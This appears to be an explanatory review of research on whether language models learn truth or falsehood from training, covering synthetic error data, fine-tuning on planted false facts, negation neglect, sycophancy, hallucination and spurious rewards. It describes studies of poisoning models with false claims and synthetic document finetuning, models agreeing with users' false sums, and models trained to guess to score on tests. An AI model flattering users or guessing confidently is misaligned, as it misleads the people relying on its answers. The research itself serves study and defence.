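In the clock experiments, each sum had one answer, true or false, but text on the internet often gives several answers to the same question. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, built training texts with this property and used them to train transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, from scratch. The smallest had 3.5 million weights and the largest in the main experiment had 86 million.

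Each text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with the working written out step by step. Every problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, the correct answer to "3 × (2x + 5) − 4x" is 2x + 15. In the random version, each wrong solution contained an unpredictable slip, which might lead to an answer of 2x + 11. In the coherent version, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. One such rule multiplied only the first term in a bracket, so 3 × (2x + 5) became 6x + 5 and the answer became 2x + 5.

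Krestnikov points out that when errors can take many forms, comparing the probabilities a model gives to the correct solution and a wrong one is a biased test of whether it prefers truth. If half the training solutions are correct, a model that merely reproduces the training frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50%. If it spreads the other half evenly over ten possible errors, each gets 5%, so the correct solution is ten times as likely as any one of them even though the model has no preference for truth.

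Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced:

aggregate share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions)

A model that copies the training frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take. A score above 50% means the model favours the correct solution more than its training frequency would justify. The table gives this score and greedy accuracy, the percentage of 500 test problems that each model solved when a program always picked its most probable token.

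| Weights in the model | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors | Greedy accuracy, random errors | Greedy accuracy, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 52.8% | 35.5% |

When the errors were random, the largest model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, nine points more than copying would produce. The figure would have been 77.6% if the correct solution had been compared only with the one error that appeared in the text. In a second set of texts, where each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution, the largest model scored 59.4%, and the advantage was already present in a model with 12 million weights.

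Small models put some of their probability on solutions that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' low scores do not show that they favored errors. In a related test, Krestnikov trained models on texts with no errors, where the share should be 100%. The largest model scored 99.7% and the smallest 64.1%.

When the errors were coherent, models of every size were no more likely to prefer the true solution than the false one. The scores are a little under 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and a shorter string tends to have a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. The training data contained a right rule and a wrong rule equally often, and the models gave both about the same weight.

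With greedy decoding, the largest model solved 52.8% of the problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. Part of this gap could arise without any preference for truth, because random errors spread probability over many wrong answers. Greedy decoding chooses 4 at 40% when ten wrong answers have 6% each. The result is also more about algebra than arithmetic, since none of these models ever completed the multi-step arithmetic correctly and all their correct answers came from the other three types of problem.

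### Changing the proportions

The share of false solutions in the training data had a strong effect when the errors were coherent. Raising it from 50% to 60% made the smallest model favour the false solution in 72% of problems, and at 80% the model did so in 90%. Splitting cannot distort these figures, because a single false rule gives only one wrong solution per problem.

Random errors did similar damage only when they were much more numerous. Krestnikov trained the 86-million-weight model with one, two and four random errors for every correct solution. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%, 33.3% and 20%. The trained model gave it 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%, the last of which is nearly twice the solution's frequency.

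In one of the smaller tests, Krestnikov made the false rules contradict one another, so that addition came out one too high and subtraction two too low. Anyone who checked a sum by subtracting would notice the conflict. The smallest model nonetheless favoured the correct solution in only 49% of cases, about the same as chance. The contradiction seems not to have mattered because each false rule was predictable by itself. The training objective penalises wrong predictions about text, so it penalises a contradiction between two rules only if the contradiction makes some of the text harder to predict.

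Such conflicts mattered more in another variant, where Krestnikov added steps that tied the false solutions to checks in other areas of mathematics. Models then favoured the correct solution in 60% to 71% of problems. This result relies on the biased pairwise comparison, and Krestnikov draws no firm conclusion from it. But it fits the idea that cross-checks help models favour correct solutions when the checks appear in the training text itself.

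Models also learned consistent errors outside mathematics. Krestnikov replaced names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs favoured the originals in 46% to 49% of cases.

### When is a false rule coherent to a network?

An error can follow an exact rule and still be as unpredictable as a random one for a network that has not learned the rule. Krestnikov tested this on multiplication problems, using models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. For each problem, a program chose one of about 17 or 18 possible wrong solutions for the training text. The tests differed in how the program chose.

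In the simplest case, the last digit of one number in the problem determined how far off the product was. For example, a last digit of 3 might always add 7. The models could learn this rule, and the correct share fell to between 43% and 45%. When the program chose the wrong solution at random, the correct share was between 54% and 57%. In a third test, the choice depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem. This rule was exact, but the models never learned it, and the correct share was between 53% and 56%, about the same as with random errors. Rules of intermediate difficulty gave results just under 50%.

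This supports the view that predictability protects an error from the pressure towards truth. It doesn't show that the models came to prefer the false rule. In the version they could learn, the correct solution still had a higher probability than the wrong solution that the rule selected. At 474 million weights, the correct solution had 65% of their combined probability. Its overall share was low because of the other possible errors, which may mean only that the models had become less confident in their arithmetic.

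Training can still favour the truth when the error is coherent. One false rule added the same fixed amount to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct. This is about as simple and consistent as an error can be, and it resembles the rule that the adding unit learned. Yet the models' correct share was 55.6% at 86 million weights and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Each problem had one wrong solution of nearly the same length as the correct one, so neither splitting nor length explains the result. Krestnikov offers no explanation. Perhaps the correct working around the error helped, but nobody has tested that.

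The paper's evidence no longer supports the theory in its title. Krestnikov originally argued that models favour truth because true rules are easier to compress, meaning a shorter description covers more of the text. The main evidence came from texts with two false rules, where chance decided which rule applied to each problem. The smallest model favoured the correct solution in 79% of comparisons, up from 47% with one false rule. But the aggregate share hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the jump came from splitting the false probability between two answers. Lengthening a single false rule so that it stored up to 64 constants did not raise the share either.

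Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false rule, that models of every size show this preference, and that coherent errors do better than chance. These corrections make the remaining results easier to trust, but the paper is still a preprint by a single author. Its main models are thousands of times smaller than those in commercial use, and the larger ones processed less than half of their training text. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

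### Falsehoods in ordinary text and in later training

Ordinary text also contains consistent falsehoods, such as misconceptions that many writers repeat. A model trained on it can learn to recognise what sounds true, which is often what is true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests which of the two a model has learned. The researchers prompted models with labelled claims that are as true or false as they sound, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested the models on misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly. Performance rose and fell repeatedly during pre-training, so more text did not steadily make the models better at telling truth from plausibility.

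Developers also update models by training them further on new text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, examined what happens when that text contains falsehoods. They used four Qwen 2.5 language models, whose weights are freely available and number from 0.5 billion to 7 billion. They chose 52 well-known facts and paired each with one plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. A language model wrote passages around the answers in the style of news reports, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and academic articles.

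When 10% of the new text was false, the models gave the planted answer in 21% to 28% of tests. At 50% false text, most of them gave it more than 60% of the time, and at 90% or 100% the rate was between 79% and 91%. The 3-billion-weight model resisted best, while the 7-billion-weight model had the highest rate when nearly all the text was false, so larger models were not reliably more resistant. Unclear answers became rarer as the false text increased, which suggests the models were switching to the planted answer more than becoming confused.

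Because each fact had only one false alternative, these errors should have been the most harmful kind. The models had presumably seen the correct answers many times in their original training, yet they still gave wrong ones. But the experiment had no comparison in which all the new text was true, so some of the wrong answers at 10% may be mistakes the models would have made anyway.

Churina and colleagues describe the changes as shifts in belief, but they mainly measure whether the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. Their results were more mixed when they varied the wording. In an example about what hockey players hit, the model accepted "ball" instead of "puck" in a fill-in-the-blank sentence when only 10% of the text was false. When asked the question directly, it changed its answer only when all the text was false. Between 10% and 100%, the model fails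 the reliance standard for either answer. When all the text is false, the method resembles synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true.

The full collection of facts included some mathematics, such as the square root of 49, for which the planted wrong answer was 8. Churina and colleagues did not report results by subject, so it is unclear whether the training changed answers about mathematics any less than answers about facts such as the capital of France.

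## Can training teach errors when the data contain no false claims?

Most of the experiments so far put wrong answers or false statements into the training data. A developer who removed every false statement could still produce a model that gives false answers, because training pushes a network towards whatever lowers its loss or raises its reward. True answers often do this, but agreeing with a user or guessing can too. Conversely, some models have become better at mathematics while training rewarded them for wrong answers.

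### Learning a claim from text that denies it

Suppose a developer wants a model to know that a rumour is false. The developer generates thousands of articles that report the rumour, each with a warning at the top and bottom that the story is fabricated. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned language models on documents like these, and the models usually went on to assert the rumour, though a careful reader of the documents would not believe it. The researchers named this effect negation neglect.

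The main experiment used a large Qwen3.5 model and six invented claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each claim, then asked it 50 questions of four kinds, some designed to catch a model that was only repeating its training text. Before training, the model affirmed the claims 2.5% of the time. This rose to 92.4% after training on documents without warnings and 88.6% with warnings.

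Stronger warnings hardly helped. The researchers put a denial immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim, and the models still learned it. They tried other labels with a smaller model, such as calling the claim fictional or giving it a 3% probability of being true. With each label, the model's rate of belief rose from 12.0% to above 97%. Adding the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner, worked better, but the rate of belief was still 39.9%.

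Denials did work when they were part of the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres". The researchers tested this on two claims, and belief was 0% for one and 7% for the other. The 7% came from documents saying that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was not a dentist. The model denied that he was a dentist when asked an open question, but sometimes wrote "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence about him. It had learned to associate him with the job from text that only denied he held it.

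The prediction loss partly explains why the position of the denial matters. Most tokens in an article with warnings belong to the story. Giving "Sheeran" a high probability after "the gold medal went to Ed" lowers the loss even if a warning appeared 300 words earlier. In "Ed Sheeran did not win", the model also has to predict "not", and it would predict that word poorly if it treated the claim as true.

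But a model can learn to predict the articles and also learn that the story is false, as the researchers showed with an invented eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 2015. They trained a model on articles with warnings and on 150 questions with answers that did not accept the eruption. This model denied the eruption and predicted new articles as well as a model trained on the articles alone, both with a loss of 1.12. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the articles, the model soon began to assert that the eruption had happened. The two solutions fitted the articles equally well, so the loss alone can't explain why training moved the model from one to the other. The researchers think models have a bias towards representing claims as true, but they don't know its source.

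The same documents had much less effect when the researchers put them in the model's prompt, and the model affirmed the claims only 15.3% of the time. A prompt doesn't change the weights, and the model can still refer to the warning as it writes its answer. After training, the model no longer has the documents in front of it and can use only what its weights retained.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model treat any false fact in its prompt as it treats facts from pre-training. The researchers fine-tuned the model on documents about many different facts, with each document's fact in a marked section at the start. On some tests this worked almost as well as training a model on each fact separately, but on others it fell short. The rate of belief kept rising as they added more training facts. This suggests that models can learn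 how much to trust a statement in a prompt, and that they ordinarily trust it less than what they learned in training.

Negation neglect looks at least partly like a change in belief, because the models gave the false answer to many kinds of question without users pushing them towards it. However, all the claims were about people and events, so the experiment did not test whether a model would come to accept 2 + 2 = 5 from worksheets that marked it as a mistake.

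This might not happen in ordinary training. Mathematics books contain many false statements that the text later rejects, as in a proof that begins by supposing that the square root of 2 is a fraction. Language models are trained on many such proofs and still treat the number as irrational. Similarly, they treat Harry Potter as fictional, although the novels don't say so on every page. In both cases, plenty of other text gives the correct account, whereas the fine-tuned models were trained repeatedly on one claim with little competing text.

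### Agreeing with a user's wrong sum

A model may also accept a false sum because the user does, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Fine-tuning on people's ratings could encourage it, since people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

In an early test, Wei, Huang and colleagues asked four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM, with between 8 billion and 540 billion weights, whether they agreed with each of 2,500 false additions, such as 1 + 1 = 956446 (*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, 2023). All but the smallest disagreed nearly every time. The researchers then added an introduction from a user who agreed with the sum and, in their example, claimed to be a professor of mathematics. With this introduction, all four models tended to agree with the false sum.

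Ratings may not have been the main cause of the sycophancy. Wei and colleagues compared Flan-PaLM with the same model before instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. They used questions of opinion that have no correct answer. At the smallest size, instruction tuning made the model repeat the user's view 26% more often. They suggest that the model did not learn from the training examples to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions. Larger models were also more sycophantic on these questions, for unclear reasons.

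Wei and colleagues reduced the problem with more fine-tuning. They took simple claims from public datasets, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment, and added a user's opinion that agreed or disagreed with the claim regardless of whether it was true. The model had to give the correct answer whatever the user thought. None of these examples involved mathematics, but after the training the three larger models rejected nearly all the false sums, even when the user endorsed them.

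These models could probably evaluate the sums correctly all along but had learned to follow the user's opinion instead. If that opinion had changed what they believed about addition, it is hard to see why examples about film reviews would have corrected the belief. However, the test contained only false sums, so a model that had merely learned to disagree would also have scored well.

The smallest model got worse and began to agree with every false sum. Wei and colleagues think it was too small to distinguish true claims from false ones. Such a model would find no connection between the prompts and the correct answers in the new examples. For the same reason, they removed claims that a model had got wrong before the training, and one of the larger models behaved erratically when they skipped this step.

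This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2023, Wei and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and Bard showed little sycophancy in preliminary tests. Later researchers have studied subtler kinds of pressure. In one study, described in a Stuff article (2026), researchers had a model generate true and false statements about a film or book, then asked it in a separate conversation to check them. They then mentioned one of its false statements as if it were true, with a remark such as "I really love the scene where …". Models sometimes accepted a statement presented this way even though they had correctly identified it as false.

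In a study published in 2026, University of Arizona researchers tested seven models in long conversations that repeated false statements. According to University of Arizona News, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more easily misled on obscure topics. DeepSeek-R1 scored as the easiest to persuade by argument, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. Four of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when given a second chance.

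Some models accepted a false statement at one point in a conversation and rejected it at another. Marvin Slepian, the senior author, called this dangerous, because a person relying on the model might act on whichever answer it happened to give. He also said the same faults had persisted through the three years of the study. But all seven models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the study can't show whether current models have the same faults.

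If a model changes its answer whenever the user expresses an opinion, its answer is too unstable to count as a false belief, but its correct belief is also weaker than it seemed before the user gave an opinion. Deferring to the user can be reasonable when the topic is obscure and the user might know more than the model. It isn't reasonable when the user claims that 1 + 1 = 956446, because the model can check for itself that this is false, even if the user is a professor.

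### Errors from error-free text

A language model can give false answers even when its training text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical argument for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. "Hallucination" is the usual term for a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

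Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. But it has read many sentences that give people's birthdays, and it learns that a date follows words like "was born on". Kalai and colleagues use a method of Turing's to estimate how often this leads to errors. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the list. Turing's method puts the chance that the next bird will be a new species at about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training, even if every date in the text was correct.

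This estimate follows from a more general result, which compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Count the model as accepting a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes on the test) − V/E − δ

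Here V is the number of valid statements. V/E is small for birthdays, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text. Pre-training tends to keep it small. If both terms are close to zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the statements in the test will produce false statements at least 20% of the time.

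The result applies to falsehoods of any kind, but the argument about birthdays doesn't carry over to arithmetic, because sums follow a pattern. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a program could avoid hallucinating by using a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

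Even when there is a pattern, a network may be badly suited to learning it. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old kind of language model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. Take the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". The two words before "her" and "his" are "out of", so the model must give the same probabilities in both sentences. If it gives "her" probability p and "his" probability 1 − p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first sentence and p in the second. Its average error rate is one half whatever p is, and more training text would not lower it.

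Modern models have subtler versions of this problem. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The spelling determines that there is one D, so any other answer is logically false. The model didn't need to read a false statement about the word to make this error. It receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes the individual letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

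### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues also ask why hallucinations survive later training, which developers use partly to remove them. They argue that most tests of language models reward guessing, because a correct answer gets 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", gets 0. If a model has a 10% chance of being right about a birthday, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting uncertainty earns nothing, so a developer who trains a model to score well on such tests will train it to guess. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit.

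A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average:

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is above 75%. The guess with a 10% chance of being right would now lose 2.6 points on average, while an answer with an 80% chance would still gain 0.2. A penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence is above t, so a threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point and a threshold of 90% needs 9. Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to include penalties like these and state the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. Their work later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

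Grading of this kind mainly affects a model's output. If a model gives a certain date a probability of 10%, its best-scoring answer is the date under the first scheme and "I don't know" under the second, but its estimate need not change. A model that gives three different dates in three attempts doesn't believe any of them. In practice, training for reward can also disturb the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues note that models are often well calibrated after pre-training, so that answers they assign a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time, but may become less well calibrated with later training.

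### Rewards for wrong answers

Rewarding guesses may teach a model to guess, but Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that rewarding wrong answers sometimes improves a model's mathematics. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of improving mathematical performance. Normally, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the solutions with higher rewards more probable.

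Shao and colleagues changed what earned the reward and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on the test, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
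| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the requested format | 13.8 |

To choose the wrong answers, the researchers found the model's most common answer to each training problem and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong. They then rewarded solutions that reached this answer. The training therefore encouraged mistakes that the model was already inclined to make, but the model still solved many more of the test problems than before.

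They suggest two reasons. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the rewarded solutions probably contained much correct reasoning. Also, the program could reward a solution only if it found a final answer in it, which favoured solutions that reached a clear conclusion.

Neither reason explains the gain from random rewards, which carry no information about the solutions. Shao and colleagues traced this gain to clipping, a part of the training method that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 10% can rise to 12% or fall to 8%. A token at 90% can fall to 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, which is above the maximum possible probability. Clipping therefore limits falls but not rises for tokens that are already very likely. Random rewards push in both directions equally often,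 so the net effect is to strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Without clipping, the gains disappeared or came and went by chance.

One of these habits, writing Python programs, helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote them in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run them and had to predict their output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time with Python and 28.0% without it. Training with wrong or random rewards raised the share of solutions with Python to around 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. But when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only in solutions without Python, the score on MATH-500 rose as much as before, so other habits must have contributed too.

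Models without the habit did not benefit. Wrong and random rewards did little for most of the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tried, and made some of them worse. Making Llama3.2-3B-Instruct begin its answers with the sentence about Python cut its score from 36.8% to 8.2%.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen models had already seen the test in their training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes results like these unreliable. It repeated the experiment with random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers, and added a reward for any answer except the correct one. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that misleading rewards cause a switch inside the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, but a model that had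 learned to solve the question would show the same change.

Some of the original results fit the contamination theory. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, rewarding wrong answers raised the score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 competition, whose problems were too recent for any of the models to have seen, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

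Memorisation and clipping could both contribute, since recalling an answer is another habit that training might strengthen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also examines clipping, using training problems that its researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. It concludes that random rewards mainly affect how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that the gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

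Whichever explanation is right, the wrong rewards failed to teach wrong mathematics. This may be partly because the rewarded errors followed no common rule, and the solutions shared only things like format and method. Rewarding a model for answering every sum one too high would be a harder test.

### Wrong steps in worked solutions

Worked solutions give a model much more to imitate than a reward does. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the correctness of the steps matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions written by another model, including its false starts and revisions. They then repeated the training with damaged versions of the solutions, or with solutions that reached wrong answers. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

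| Solutions used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Training on wrong answers improved the model almost as much as training on right ones. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because most of it comes from a test of 30 competition problems, of which the model solved nine after training on wrong answers and twelve after training on right ones. Training also raised the model's score well above its starting level when 70% of the digits in the examples were replaced, which produced steps such as "1 + 1 = 3".

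Shuffling correct steps did more harm. A model trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of its answers with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure of the reasoning, such as when to check a result or try another approach, and that the content of individual steps matters much less.

This supports the view that a model has already learned most of the mathematics and that the demonstrations teach it how to use what it has learned. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether false steps could teach false mathematics, because a solution with a wrong final answer may contain only one mistake, and random digits follow no rule that a model could learn. Li and colleagues tested the damaged solutions on only one model, again from the Qwen family, although seven of eight models improved with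 undamaged solutions.

The fall to 2.7% shows that there is a limit to how much corruption in the training data a model can tolerate. With every digit replaced, correct calculation no longer helped the model predict any of the training text, and it could do no better than predict random digits. It may have lost its ability to calculate, or it may only have learned to write meaningless digits in long solutions. Asking it for simple sums in a different format would help to tell which, but the published scores cover only the four mathematics tests.

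## Does a network that can state the rules of arithmetic follow them?

A language model may write perfect working for an answer that it reached in some other way, and it may still be able to add when the working it writes is meaningless digits. If a user asks how to add 36 and 59, most models describe the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the model's stated rule. Its learned regularity is the pattern in its weights that produces 95, which may be nothing like the school method. Stating a rule and following it are separate abilities, since a parrot could learn to recite the school method without being able to add, and a pocket calculator adds correctly without describing anything.

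Many methods give the same correct answers, so a network's answers aren't enough to identify its method. To find out which one it uses, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity, then change it and see whether the answers change. The best-understood case is a small network that can't state any rule, because it outputs only numbers.

### Adding by turning a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network first memorised these and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network calculates the sums.

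The network treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°. That is the position of 2, so 9 + 5 = 2 on this clock.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself. If the hand of the clock has a length of 1, the cosine is the height of its tip above the centre, and the sine is the distance of the tip to the right. Let w be the angle of one hour. The network then adds a and b in three steps:

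1. It looks up the cosine and sine of wa and wb. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5.

2. It combines them to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

   This is the position of 2 o'clock.

3. It gives every possible answer c a score:

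   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is highest when c is the right answer. For 9 + 5, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

On a clock with 113 hours, one hour is only 3.2°, so the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network avoids such near-ties by using five angles for each number, corresponding to clocks on which one hour moves the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the answers next to it about −2.

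Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they removed the five frequencies, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead, it did slightly better than the original network. They also replaced its output scores with scores calculated from the cosine formula, and its loss on new sums fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047.

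The network follows a rule for addition that nobody gave it and that it has no way to state. The training data didn't determine the method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which different training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same sums. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the final stage of grokking to weight decay, which removes unneeded frequencies. This agrees with the earlier finding that weight decay removes memorised exceptions.

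### Spirals in language models

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else in ordinary text, so their methods are harder to find. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three added numbers from 0 to 99, with 77% to 98% accuracy.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix. The distance along the helix gives the number's rough size. The position around it gives the remainder when the number is divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100, with a separate circle for each. The number 17 is at positions 1, 2, 7 and 17 on these circles, respectively.

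To check that the models use this spiral, the researchers used patching, which means overwriting part of a model's internal activity while it runs. For example, if a model is adding 40 and 25, they replace its activity for 40 with the spiral's point for 17, then measure how much the model's score for the answer 42 rises. In GPT-J, patching in the model's full activity for the new number raised the score by up to 8.34 points, and patching in the spiral alone raised it by up to 7.21. A polynomial curve with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. A spiral fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the original spiral's result.

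They concluded that the models add much as Nanda's network does. Early layers place the two numbers on spirals, middle layers combine these into a spiral for the total, and late layers produce the answer from it. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two spirals, but they suspect that it uses the cosine formula. The spiral explained other tasks, such as whole-number division, less well than addition, and the evidence for addition was weaker in Llama than in the other two models.

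### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave a rival account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied two of the same models and two versions of Llama 3. They found that many individual units follow crude rules of thumb. In the subtraction 226 − 68, for example, one unit becomes active because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other units respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single unit picks out 158, but their combined contributions give it the highest score. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

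About 200 units in each of the middle and late layers were enough to account for most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic performance. The researchers matched 91% of these units to a rule of thumb. When they switched off all the units matched to a given rule, accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. In Pythia, switching off 25 units per layer whose rules fitted the problem reduced accuracy almost to zero.

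The heuristics also help to explain the model's mistakes. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the right answer slightly less support.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use no single algorithm, and that the circles are only part of what happens. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that their algorithm may be one of several working together. The two accounts also overlap, since a unit that responds when the answer ends in 5 is a heuristic in the first and a detector of a position on the circle of ten in the second. The remaining disagreement is about whether the model computes the total as a single quantity before it chooses an answer, or whether separate units promote answers directly.

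### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea of a single quantity, at least in one model. It tests Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. This is surprising because the model represents the months as points on a circle, so one would expect it to add by rotating around that circle, as Nanda's network does around its own.

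Feucht and colleagues patched a model's internal activity from one task into another. When they inserted the activity for the total in "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. It tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, when they inserted the activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. Only 28 units in one layer did the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The units formed clusters, each handling one of the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark had described. One can therefore see the units as simple heuristics that together compute a total.

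The model often failed on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. When the researchers inserted its internal activity from these failures into an addition problem, it gave the right total (30 for the October question) in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

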